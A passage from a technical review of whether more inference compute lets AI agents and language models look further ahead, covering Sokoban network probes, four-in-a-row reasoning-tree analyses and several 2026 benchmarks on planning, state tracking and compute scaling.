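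Probes measure lookahead depth more directly than choices do. With a similar probe, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The probe also supported their account of pacing. They scored the decoded plans with F1, which penalises both missed and false predictions. Plans scored 51 per cent at the start of a cycle and 68 per cent at matched moments outside cycles, but they improved about 1.6 times as fast during cycles as outside them.

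In the corridors of length 14, the decoded plan at first sent the agent straight into the near box, which would push the box onto the entrance target. Over the next few thinking steps, a planned path appeared at the far end of the corridor and grew backward towards the entrance. When the path reached the entrance target, the planned first move changed so that the agent would push the near box aside. In the examples Bush and colleagues illustrate, the agent failed without thinking steps and succeeded with five.

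The order of events suggests that the growing path made the agent change its move. Bush and colleagues tested a similar idea on 200 levels of the same kind, with corridors of various lengths. The agent solved none of them without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. The researchers then removed the thinking steps and wrote part of the plan into the network instead. At the entrance square, they added the pattern of numbers that represents the agent stepping onto that square and into the corridor. They repeated this until the near box moved.

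With this addition, the agent solved levels it had otherwise failed. The method worked very well when applied to the second of the network's three layers. The added pattern did not specify where to push the near box, so the network still had to compute that. The test resembles the control in which the experimenter states the later outcome.

### Why the later reward must already have counted

Bush and colleagues kept the network's weights and training objective the same, but with more thinking steps the agent gave up the quick point to complete the level. Under the exclusion assumption, this switch means that the agent already valued completing the level and that limited foresight caused its earlier mistake.

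Even with fixed weights, a recurrent network's internal state changes with every thinking step, and those changes could in principle make the agent value delayed rewards more. The corridor results alone do not rule this out, because a longer corridor takes more computation to plan and more time to walk, which delays the payoff. If each thinking step had made the agent slightly more patient, longer corridors would also have needed more steps.

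This explanation is unlikely because the move changed when the planned path reached the entrance, and adding one piece of the plan could replace the thinking steps. The training discount also seems too mild to explain the failures. Lengthening the corridor from 2 squares to 14 adds about 24 steps if the agent walks the extra distance both ways, which roughly halves the value of the final reward. That reward would still be worth more than an immediate point unless the whole solution took more than 75 steps.

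The crossed design described earlier would separate lookahead from delay, but it is hard to apply to a trained network. The rewards do not appear on the board, so postponing the final reward of 10 during a test would not change the network's input. Researchers could instead train networks with different discounts. With a discount of 0.7 per step, a reward of 10 is worth less than 1 after seven steps. A network trained with this discount should keep plugging long corridors even when thinking steps extend its plan as far as the entrance. But it might never learn to plan that far, because doing so would add so little to its discounted reward.

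### Search, or one plan that improves?

Researchers have disagreed about what the network does during a thinking step. Bush and colleagues argue that it searches. In their examples, paths grow forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time. The network drops routes that turn out to be impossible, and when two boxes are heading for the same target, it sends one elsewhere.

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly. They define search as producing several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They looked for a stored value for each competing plan and found none. The number of thinking steps a level needed was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. On this view, the network uses rules of thumb to keep improving its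 plan.

The disagreement has since narrowed, and the two groups share a member. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the process through the network's weights and also described paths growing from both ends. When a path hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route emerge. When two routes compete for the same square, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker.

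Both accounts support the premise that extra compute extends the agent's lookahead, but the mechanism affects what can be inferred about patience. The network usually picks the shorter of two routes because the two ends of that planned path meet sooner. This looks like a dislike of delay, but the 2025 paper found that the strength of a planned path does not reflect its length, even though training had penalised every step.

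The researchers started the network with two unfinished paths in its internal state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each path had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. Its apparent preference for quick solutions therefore depended on which path was closer to completion. Someone who saw only the network's ordinary choices could mistake this dependence for a time preference.

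### Where thinking steps stop helping

Zig-zag levels are simple but long, and require the agent to push boxes from one side of the board to the other through a series of long lanes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their network solved all of these levels up to 15 × 15 but failed at 16 × 16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. On these larger levels, it pushed boxes through some lanes but could not find the rest of the route.

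The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. To run it on larger ones, the researchers replaced its final part with simple probes, which chose the same move as the original 77.9 per cent of the time on medium-difficulty levels. The probes may have caused some of the failures on large boards. But the modified network solved one large level only after 128 thinking steps, so it could benefit from a very large number of them.

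According to the 2025 paper, the zig-zag failure occurs because the signal that represents a planned path fades as the path gets longer. On a large board, the signal disappears before the route is complete, and more thinking steps do not restore it. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the internal state by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25. Multiplying them by 1.4 caused the plan on one 40 × 40 level to get stuck in a loop.

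The dose-response curve for the larger zig-zag levels was therefore flat because of a limit in the network, but an outside observer could have mistaken this for indifference to distant targets. Language models also have architectural limits, and an experimenter who cannot adjust the weights has a harder time telling such a limit from a preference.

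## Do language models look further ahead when they reason longer?

Language models tend to play games better when they reason for longer, but there is little evidence that this is because they look further ahead. A model can write out several future moves and then choose as if it had considered only the first. Lookahead depth counts only the steps that an agent takes into account when choosing, so the depth of the written reasoning doesn't measure it.

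### Turning reasoning into search trees

The most detailed evidence comes from four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four pieces wins. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament between 27 language models, counting each effort setting of a model as a separate entrant. Every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Chess and Go appear so often in training data that a model might play them from memory, which is less likely with four-in-a-row. The game also has no small early reward to choose over winning, so it tests foresight separately from patience.

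The researchers could read 9,696 complete reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) from 14 of the entrants. The providers of the other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, return only summaries.

GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves considered in it. For example, a trace might cover one square with two possible replies by the opponent, then a second square with no replies. Its tree would have two first moves, with two branches below one of them. Depth is measured in plies, or half-moves. To check the method, a human annotator drew trees for 140 traces. The annotator's tree and GPT-5's had the same maximum depth for 98.6 per cent of these traces and matched entirely for 75 per cent. Trees that didn't match typically differed by a single move.

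The trees were shallow. Average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models, with a mean of 1.78, so the typical trace barely reached the opponent's reply. Models with larger trees won more games. When Chen and colleagues predicted win rates from depth and breadth (the number of first moves considered) together, breadth was a significant predictor (p = 0.0025) and depth was not (p = 0.82). But they compared few models, and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, so depth may still have had a modest effect.

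### Which parts of the tree affect the move?

Chen and colleagues then tested four rules for predicting a model's move from its tree. All four score a board position *s* with *h*(*s*), which counts patterns such as two or three pieces in an open line.

- The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores the position after every legal move.
- The myopic rule scores the position after each first move in the trace and ignores everything deeper.
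- The full-tree rule scores the positions where the written lines end and passes those scores back, as Samuel's checkers program did.
- The discount rule mixes the score of each position with the scores passed back from below it.

In the discount rule, a position where a written line ends has the value *h*(*s*). Any other position has the value

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\,B(s) ,$$

where *B*(*s*) is the value passed back from the next positions in the trace: the highest of their values on the model's turn and the lowest on the opponent's. Here γ is the weight on deeper positions, not a discount for delay as in earlier sections. At γ = 0 the rule is myopic, and at γ = 1 it uses the full tree.

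Suppose one move leads to a position scoring 0.6, but the trace includes a reply that lowers the score to −0.8. A second move leads to a position scoring 0.2, and its worst reply lowers the score to 0.1. The myopic rule picks the first move and the full-tree rule picks the second. The discount rule picks the second when γ is above about 0.31.

The myopic rule fitted all 13 language models with enough data better than the full-tree rule did. It alone predicted the right move on 1,236 turns, while the full-tree rule alone did so on 512. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. When the researchers replaced the scoring patterns with a more generic set, γ was zero for 10 of the 13 models and never exceeded 0.44.

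A model with a γ of zero can still take the opponent's next move into account, because the score of the current position already reflects threats such as three opposing pieces in an open line. Similarly, a good leaf evaluation accounts for moves beyond the depth of the search. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats also won more often.

The comparison may also be unfair to the full-tree rule. The rule scores a move by the worst reply in the trace, so if a model examines replies to only one of two equally good moves, that move will usually get the lower score. Models may well examine their favourite moves most closely. The rule would then predict the model's choice badly even if the deeper analysis had influenced it.

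### Cutting passages out of the reasoning

A second experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a scoring rule. Chen and colleagues removed passages from the traces of three models and made each model choose its move again using only the remaining text, without reasoning further. The table shows how often the move changed.

| What the researchers removed | Moves that changed, by model |
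|---|---|
| The final decision and all passages on the most-discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The final decision and all passages on the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but keeping passages that mention only the chosen move itself | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping passages that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The reasoning affects which move the model chooses, since removing the discussion of the chosen move often changes the choice. Nearly all of that effect comes from passages about the move itself, and restoring the passages about replies makes little further difference.

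However, a passage that mentions only the chosen move may contain a conclusion based on deeper analysis, such as "this square is safe". That conclusion stays in the text even if the analysis behind it is removed. The experiment therefore shows that a model can make the same choice without rereading its lookahead, but the lookahead may still have shaped the conclusion.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports a similar gap between reasoning and choice in a chess-playing language model that learned to reason in internal vectors instead of words. Training raised its share of legal moves from 48 to 61 per cent. But in tests that interfered with the vectors, its play did not rely on their specific content.

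These findings complicate the compute test. When an agent describes a later outcome and then ignores it, that is not enough to show that its preferences explain the choice. The behavior looks like a short-horizon preference, but in four-in-a-row the later outcome is winning or losing the game, which the model is supposed to care about.

### One model at two effort settings

Most of the tournament compares different models, which differ in much more than inference-time compute. Among the models with complete traces, only GPT-OSS-120B played at both medium and high effort with the same weights. At high effort it produced larger trees and won more often, which Chen and colleagues call causal evidence that search effort improves play.

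The comparison shows that raising the effort setting improved play, but it is less clear that the larger trees caused the improvement. The model may also have read the board more accurately or checked its answer more often.

The model showed no sign of relying more on deep positions at high effort. With the original scoring patterns, γ was near zero at both settings. With the generic patterns, it was 0.44 at medium effort and 0.21 at high effort. A position two plies beyond the first move, where a written line ends, can contribute up to 19 per cent of that move's score when γ is 0.44, but only up to about 4 per cent when it is 0.21. Two estimates from one model are not enough to establish that γ falls with more effort.

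A model can play better by searching more widely without looking further ahead. Suppose a position has 20 legal moves, and the model recognises the only good one as soon as it considers it. A model that considers four moves at random finds the good move 20 per cent of the time, and a model that considers eight finds it 40 per cent of the time, though both search only one ply deep.

The same uncertainty applies to a tic-tac-toe experiment in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026). Raising the effort setting from low to high increased GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves from 73 to 88 per cent, using about seven times as many tokens, and GPT-5 mini's from 76 to 92 per cent, using about five times as many. The models could have improved by looking further ahead, but also by considering more candidate moves or misreading the board less often.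 Grading the positions by required lookahead, as described earlier, would help to tell these explanations apart.

### Newer models on harder tasks

Results from the second half of 2026 confirm that more effort often improves performance, and they cast doubt on any general claim that language models cannot use long reasoning. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. Half of the score comes from yes-or-no questions and half from questions with a numerical answer, such as the smallest number of steps needed to collect a given number of tokens in one place. The table shows accuracy on the hardest set, where guessing would score about 25 per cent.

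| Model | Medium effort | High effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.3% | 59.8% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.1% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.6% | 55.0% | 56.5% |

To score 77.8 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol must have answered at least 56 per cent of the numerical questions correctly, even if it got every yes-or-no question right. At medium effort, it could have answered at most about 13 per cent of them correctly, assuming it did no worse than guessing on the yes-or-no questions. A model is unlikely to find the answers to these numerical questions without working through the steps, so the extra reasoning must have affected its answers. But some of them ask how many states the net can reach, which requires a wide search as well as a deep one, so the gain can't be attributed to depth alone.

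*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Go problems where they had to find the key move in a local fight over whether a group of stones lives or dies. When Kimi-K2.5 had to find the move without a list of options, its search trees were about five steps deep, which is deeper than the trees language models wrote in four-in-a-row. It searched to about the same depth and used about 30,000 tokens on easy, medium and hard problems alike, but its accuracy fell from 27.8 per cent on the easy problems to 4.4 per cent on the hard ones. Stronger models considered the right move earlier and stayed with it, and longer reasoning did not necessarily mean a better search.

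Some evidence suggests that models do use lookahead. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated 50 new card games with betting and measured how much the best action in each depended on later play. On identical deals, all four model families won more chips with a high thinking budget than with a low one, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain of 0.53 chips per game was statistically significant.

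In a separate analysis, another language model rated the planning depth of each reasoning trace. Deeper planning was correlated with larger winnings in the games where later play mattered most, as we would expect if models act on their plans. However, a third factor, such as a better grasp of the rules, might explain both.

Shadarevian and colleagues also found that the leading models' advantage was largest in games where later play mattered more. GPT-6 Astra, which they added in September 2026, chose an action that was optimal against a perfect opponent in 99.1 per cent of the decisions they could score. They could not solve the largest games, which were also the hardest. A crude short-sighted rule is unlikely to produce such strong play, but a model that evaluates the current position very well could play well with little lookahead. The four-in-a-row analysis doesn't show how far ahead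 newer closed models look, because it needs complete reasoning traces.

### How far ahead do people look?

People appear to look further ahead than language models in four-in-a-row. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) fitted a search program to people's moves and estimated that they plan 4 to 6 plies ahead. The program builds a tree by repeatedly extending the most promising line, drops moves that look poor, and sometimes overlooks a pattern on the board, as a distracted person might.

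This estimate is not directly comparable with the 1.78 plies for language models, because it comes from a model fitted to people's choices, while the language-model figure comes from written text. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that people plan later moves only loosely, and that the fitted model often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing. Their estimate is also higher than players' own reports suggest.

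A language model can also look further ahead than its written text shows. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to find the correct next step without writing out the steps in between. The model reached 98 per cent accuracy on problems that required up to 256 steps of lookahead.

People plan further ahead with practice. Over five sessions, 30 people gained about 90 Elo points, of which van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. They also found that planning depth and playing strength rose with experience among 1,000 people who played on a mobile app.

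In another experiment, 30 other people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move, with the limit chosen at random for each game. Longer limits increased their estimated planning depth but did not improve their play. The fitted program suggests that people overlooked more patterns when they had more time, and that this cancelled out the benefit of searching deeper. GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, played better with more compute but showed no sign of looking further ahead, so playing strength is a poor measure of planning depth.

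People who are new to a game seem to look only a short way ahead. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied over 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all new to the participants. Before playing, 238 people in one experiment judged how likely each side was to win. A model that simulates about six games, looking one step ahead at each turn, explained 81 per cent of the variation in their judgements, while a model that searches to a depth of about five explained 65 per cent. The one-step model also captured how people generally chose moves when they first played.

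Beginners may therefore be a better comparison for the language models than practised players. But Chen and colleagues point out that beginners save time and effort by thinking shallowly, whereas a language model may write a long analysis and then use little of it.

### Good moves beside a false board

A model can write a plan for a position that doesn't exist. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small language models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) to play tic-tac-toe. The training rewarded legal moves, optimal moves and the correct answer format, but not truthful reasoning. The best model chose an optimal move in 77 per cent of positions it had not seen in training.

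In one example, the model's stated reasoning is that taking a certain square will force the opponent to block at the centre and lead to a win. The model plays that move, which is optimal, but its description of the board is wrong, and the centre is already occupied. In another example, the model counts two of its own pieces and one empty square when there are one piece and six empty squares, but it still picks an optimal move.

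Nagar and Tan treat these cases as signs that the model's written plan is detached from its choice of move, but the examples are weaker evidence than they first appear. In the first position, the model loses whichever of the two remaining squares it takes, so both moves count as optimal. In the second, four of the six legal moves avoid defeat, so a random choice would be optimal two-thirds of the time. The false descriptions still show that a plan can look like foresight without being a forecast of the real game.

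An experiment on the model's internal activity gives stronger evidence about how it chooses moves. Nagar and Tan took pairs of boards with different best moves. They recorded the model's late-layer activity on the first board and copied it into the model's processing of the second, just before it answered. The model then played the best move for the first board in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 12 when the copied activity came from an unrelated board. Copying activity from the middle layers had no effect.

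They also found that training did not make strategic situations, such as a forced block, easier to detect in the network. But they checked only at the end of the prompt, so they would have missed any planning the model did while writing its reasoning.

### Running a company for 50 days instead of 500

Unlike board games, business simulations involve real delays between costs and rewards. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), language models ran a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Each model started with $1 million and no customers, and its score was the cash left at the end. The model pays for advertising and research immediately, but the revenue may take weeks to arrive.

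Of the 16 models, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended their best run with more than $1 million. Claude Fable 5 did best with $12.6 million, but a simple rule-based program earned $15.8 million.

In a separate test, the researchers told models to maximise their cash over 50 days, and none finished above its starting balance. Long delays therefore can't be the only reason that models struggle, or the shorter run should have been much easier. But a shorter run also leaves less time to recover the cost of winning the first customers, so the two versions differ in more than the foresight they require.

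In CEO-Bench, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu ran every model at its maximum reasoning effort, so the results don't show how performance changes with reasoning effort. They also ran two models inside the coding programs Claude Code and Codex, which is the closest they came to varying compute. The models took fewer turns per simulated day and earned less, but these programs also give a model different instructions, so the lower earnings may not be due to the fewer turns.

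The benchmark does check foresight, because each week the models forecast their cash balance four weeks ahead. In the first month, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that went bankrupt in every run. Repeating the benchmark at several effort settings could show whether more reasoning improves the forecasts, and whether the models also spend better when their forecasts improve.

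### Why would a model ignore its own lookahead?

Chen and colleagues suggest three explanations for the four-in-a-row results, and more than one could be true.

A model may be unable to carry the value of a final position back to the first move through a long text. To use a deep line, it has to evaluate the final position, retain that value, compare it with the values of other lines and update its estimate of the first move. Search methods such as FLARE store, compare and update these values outside the model, which may be part of why they help.

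Newer models can follow chains much longer than two plies, at least in logic. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), GPT-5.5 remained highly accurate up to 16 steps of deduction, and Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate up to 12. Both did much worse on longer chains. A game tree also requires comparing branches, so success at deduction doesn't rule out this explanation.

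Models may instead have learned rules of thumb that usually work without deeper search. Blocking an opponent's three-in-a-row is usually right, and a model can detect the threat without considering any further moves. Training that rewards only the final move does little to make that move depend on the model's written plan. The curriculum study supports this explanation, because a very small model learned to look far ahead when its training problems gradually required more lookahead. Those problems were not adversarial games, though, so the skill might not transfer to such games.

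The last explanation is that models give less weight to distant predictions because those are less reliable. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) found that accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each step. In one type of task, the three strongest models kept about 92 or 93 per cent of their accuracy at each step, or about 73 per cent after four steps. GPT-4o-mini kept 69 per cent at each step, or about 22 per cent after four.

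Errors of this size would justify giving distant positions less weight, but they would not justify a strong model ignoring its opponent's next reply. Failures can also have other causes. In a game that requires players to reason about each other's reasoning, *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the target depth because its chain of reasoning was the wrong length, not because it worked out the steps incorrectly.

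A better reason for distrust is that the trees include few of the opponent's replies. The 140 traces that the annotator checked by hand contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies, so most first moves had no reply beneath them. The worst reply in such a sparse tree may be much less damaging than the worst reply possible on the board, and a model that gave it full weight could easily choose badly.

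Learned rules of thumb and these sparse trees together seem to explain the results best, because neither requires assuming that models can't use deeper search. Experimenters could test this by giving a model a complete and correct tree of replies for each candidate move. If the model then chose well in positions where its rules of thumb fail, the problem would be how it builds its trees. If it still chose the move that looked best after one ply, it would be failing to use even reliable lookahead.

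## When more compute stops helping, what limit has been reached?

A short-horizon preference would produce a flat dose-response curve, but five other causes can produce one too. The table gives a test for each. Its examples are invented or come from earlier sections.

| Why the curve is flat | What this means | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task needs no further lookahead | The agent already sees everything that matters to the choice | A search four steps deep, when the later reward arrives at step four | Add tasks with a greater required lookahead and check whether their curves rise |
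| The budget is too small | The highest dose is too low for choices to start changing | Tracing eight events takes 8,000 tokens, but the highest dose is 1,000 | Raise the highest dose at least tenfold and count unfinished answers |
| The agent does not use the budget | The dose offered rises, but the compute used does not | A model offered 16,000 tokens stops after 3,000 | Record the tokens used, or make the agent continue |
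| Predictions go wrong with distance | Each further step adds error until the forecast is useless | A model that is right 95 per cent of the time at each step, but only about 60 per cent of the time over ten steps | Compare forecasts with real outcomes at each distance, then supply an exact simulator |
| The architecture cannot hold the state | The agent loses track of the situation, however long it computes | The Sokoban network that failed on zig-zag levels larger than 15 × 15 | Let a separate program keep track of the state |
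| The agent does not value the later outcome enough | The agent knows about the later outcome but gives it too little weight | An agent with a discount factor of 0.7 takes 3 now over 10 after four steps at any search depth | State both outcomes in full, then shorten the delay |

If an agent is patient and already sees far enough ahead, its share of long-run choices levels off near 100 per cent. Any of the other causes can keep that share near zero, so we can't identify the limit from the choices alone.

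### How flat is flat?

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measure how fast a score is still growing at the largest budget they tested. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. If *y*(*B*) is the score at the largest budget *B*, the growth rate is

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

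percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything below 1 point as weak growth, which means that the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points.

A choice experiment would need very many runs to meet this standard. With 100 runs per dose and a share of long-run choices near one half, the difference between two doses has a standard error of about 7 points. The standard error of the growth rate is then about 23 points per tenfold increase in dose if one dose is twice the other, but only about 7 if it is ten times the other. Experimenters should therefore compare doses that are far apart before they call a curve flat.

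### What larger budgets uncovered

Many evaluations stop adding compute while performance is still rising. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) describes tests on cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. AISI summarises a model's ability as its 80 per cent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time.

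When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the fitted horizon of the most capable models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8 per cent of the tasks, and up to 50 million for some of these. A longer simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluation capped at 2.5 million tokens would have recorded the attack and all of those tasks as failures.

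Time limits can have the same effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares Codex and Terminus-2, two programs that let a language model work on a computer. With OpenAI models, Codex scored much higher at the standard time limit, but most of the gap closed when both had up to 32 times as long. Terminus-2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower.

By contrast, more compute barely raised scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that AISI graded against criteria written by physicians. When McFadyen and colleagues increased the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million, the average score of six models rose by only 0.3 points. All six had levelled off within the original 16,000 tokens.

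This plateau is weak evidence of what the models could do with 10 million tokens, because they hardly ever used that many. The experimenters ended a run when a model had given essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. Every HealthBench run ended this way when models received no feedback on their answers, as did 99.5 per cent of runs when models could see their scores. McFadyen and colleagues could not determine whether scores levelled off because the models lacked medical knowledge, because the grader could not recognise further improvement, or because the set-up did not suit the task.

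Forcing agents to keep working can rule out an unused budget as the cause of a plateau. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) forced five models to continue until they reached a set budget. Accuracy generally rose at first and then levelled off or fell, at a point that depended on the model and the type of task. So some plateaus are not caused by agents stopping early, and extra work can make results worse, as extra search did for MuZero in some games.

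### A long task need not require a long look ahead

AISI's time horizon measures ability, not how far ahead an agent plans. An agent may complete a 14-hour task by trying something, reading the result and choosing the next step, without considering more than a few steps at once. Conversely, a person may take one minute to choose a chess move that depends on a position eight moves later.

Agents in AISI's tests used the extra tokens to carry out the task as well as to think. AISI found that the compute an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take, even when it counts only the successful run that used the least compute for each task. It interprets this as the minimum compute needed to do the work the task requires.

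The rise from 2 to 14 hours therefore shows that small budgets understate agents' ability, but not that larger budgets help agents see further ahead. Tasks that require different amounts of lookahead but the same amount of work could test that.

### The Deterministic Horizon

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that language models reach a limit on tasks where every step must be exactly right. In their main test, a model must put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbouring items. They measure difficulty by the smallest number of swaps needed. An ordinary search program solves these puzzles in under a tenth of a second.

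GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 78 per cent of puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34 per cent of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10 per cent of those that needed more than 50. Guo and colleagues define the deterministic horizon as the number of steps at which accuracy falls to 50 per cent. This horizon ranged from 19 to 31 steps across twelve models.

They explain the decline with an error rate that grows along the chain of reasoning. For GPT-4o, the fitted chance of an error at step *d* is 0.02 + 0.001*d*, or about 2 per cent at the start and 5 per cent at step 30. The chance of getting through *m* steps without an error is then at most about

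$$e^{-0.02m - 0.0005m^2} ,$$

which falls to one half at about 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 2 per cent, it would take about 34. At the fitted rate, a user who wanted 95 per cent reliability could trust the model for only about two steps.

Guo and colleagues attribute the growing error to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, which they suggest spreads too thinly as the reasoning gets longer. But the spread they measured accounts for only about 11 per cent of the growth in the formula, and they did not measure the process that would have to account for the rest. The decline in accuracy is much better established than this explanation.

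### Preference for short reasoning is not impatience

Guo and colleagues also compare two explanations, which they call preference and capability. The preference explanation is that models could track the state correctly but prefer short reasoning. This is different from a preference for early reward, which is one of the two causes of short-sighted behaviour. The puzzles offer no early reward, and a model gains nothing by stopping too soon.

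| Change | Gain predicted if models merely prefer short reasoning | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on solutions of the ideal length | At least 5 points | 0.9 points |
| A prompt that encourages longer reasoning | More than 10 points | 0.8 points |

Access to an exact solver raised accuracy on puzzles of more than 20 steps from 17–42 per cent to 76–94 per cent. The models could therefore understand the puzzle and usually pass on a correct answer, so a lack of ability is the better explanation for their failures. However, the solver found the whole sequence of swaps for them, so it is unclear from this gain whether the models had trouble finding the sequence or keeping track of the row.

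The comparison with preference is less decisive than the table suggests. Guo and colleagues chose the predicted gains themselves and ran the training experiment on only one model, with 8 billion parameters. Telling models how many swaps the best solution needed raised accuracy by 5.7 points on average, which would pass their 5-point threshold for a preference. They also capped visible output at 8,192 tokens and ran OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini at medium effort, so the limits they report for those two models are lower bounds.

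Even conclusive evidence that a model doesn't prefer short reasoning would not show whether it is impatient, because a patient model and an impatient one would have the same reason to solve these puzzles.

### Do later models pass the limit?

The best models of late 2026 can follow far more than 31 exact steps. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave models documents in which five people repeatedly swap rooms and asked where everyone ended up. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each answered correctly on all five documents with 1,000 swaps, using only their own reasoning. Four of the other seven models solved none, but one of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra, ran out of output tokens every time, so its score shows only that the budget was too small.

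Guo and colleagues said in their conference slides that their conclusion would change if reasoning without tools matched the accuracy of tools beyond the horizon. Lee's three best models achieved this on a related but easier task, so the limit of 19 to 31 steps is not fixed for all language models. In Lee's task, the documents state every swap, so the model doesn't have to find the sequence. The state is also smaller, since five people can occupy five rooms in only 120 ways, whereas 16 items have about 21 trillion possible orders. A larger state may still lower the limit.

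This performance depends on extra reasoning, which can remove limits that the architecture imposes when the model reasons less. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, such a network cannot follow arbitrarily long sequences of rearrangements of five items unless it writes out intermediate steps. In one of Lee's tests, Qwen3.8-27B correctly combined just two rearrangements in 3 of 100 cases without visible reasoning and in 96 of 100 with it.

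Recent models still fail at harder tasks. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested four of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on long lists of changes to variables. All four did well when each change simply set a variable to a given value. When changes depended on current values, as in adding 5 to a variable or swapping two variables, accuracy fell to chance for inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

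Lee repeated part of this benchmark and found that similar failures can have different causes. The table shows results for 30 problems in which variables change by amounts added to their current values.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with a cap of 16,384 output tokens | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Answers that hit the cap | 13 | 2 |
| Correct among finished answers | 17 of 17 | 1 of 28 |
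| Correct with four times the cap and high effort | not tested | 4 of 30 |
| Correct when a program kept track of the variables | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Claude Opus 5.5 failed only when it ran out of tokens. GPT-6 Sol usually finished but gave a wrong answer, and a much larger token budget hardly helped. It succeeded when a program applied the changes for it, so it could read each change but had trouble keeping track of the variables. The experiment does not show whether the architecture or the training was responsible.

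### When the agent's picture of the world is wrong

An agent can also choose badly because it is wrong about the present situation. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) had agents keep a written record of a simulated world and compared it with the true state after every step. In 71 to 78 per cent of the failed runs they examined near the difficulty level where success dropped sharply, the record became unreliable before the agent first attempted an impossible action, typically two steps earlier. The agents used two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, so stronger models may keep an accurate record for longer.

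The same comparison would be useful in a foresight experiment, but the experimenter has to choose the test cases carefully. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested how well seven models with reasoning switched on, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could predict the results of actions. They predicted the resulting state correctly in 99 to 100 per cent of cases where the action changed nothing, but in only 19 to 25 per cent of cases where it changed something. A forecasting test in which most actions change nothing would therefore greatly overstate how well these models foresee consequences.

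*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that designers of some reinforcement learning methods limit lookahead to the number of steps the learned model can predict accurately. More compute would not extend such an agent's lookahead unless the designer also raised the limit, even if the agent placed a high value on distant rewards.

### Failing to carry out a plan

An agent may foresee the later reward, choose to pursue it, and then make a mistake on the way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this failure by giving models all the knowledge they needed and removing the need to plan. Each model got a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

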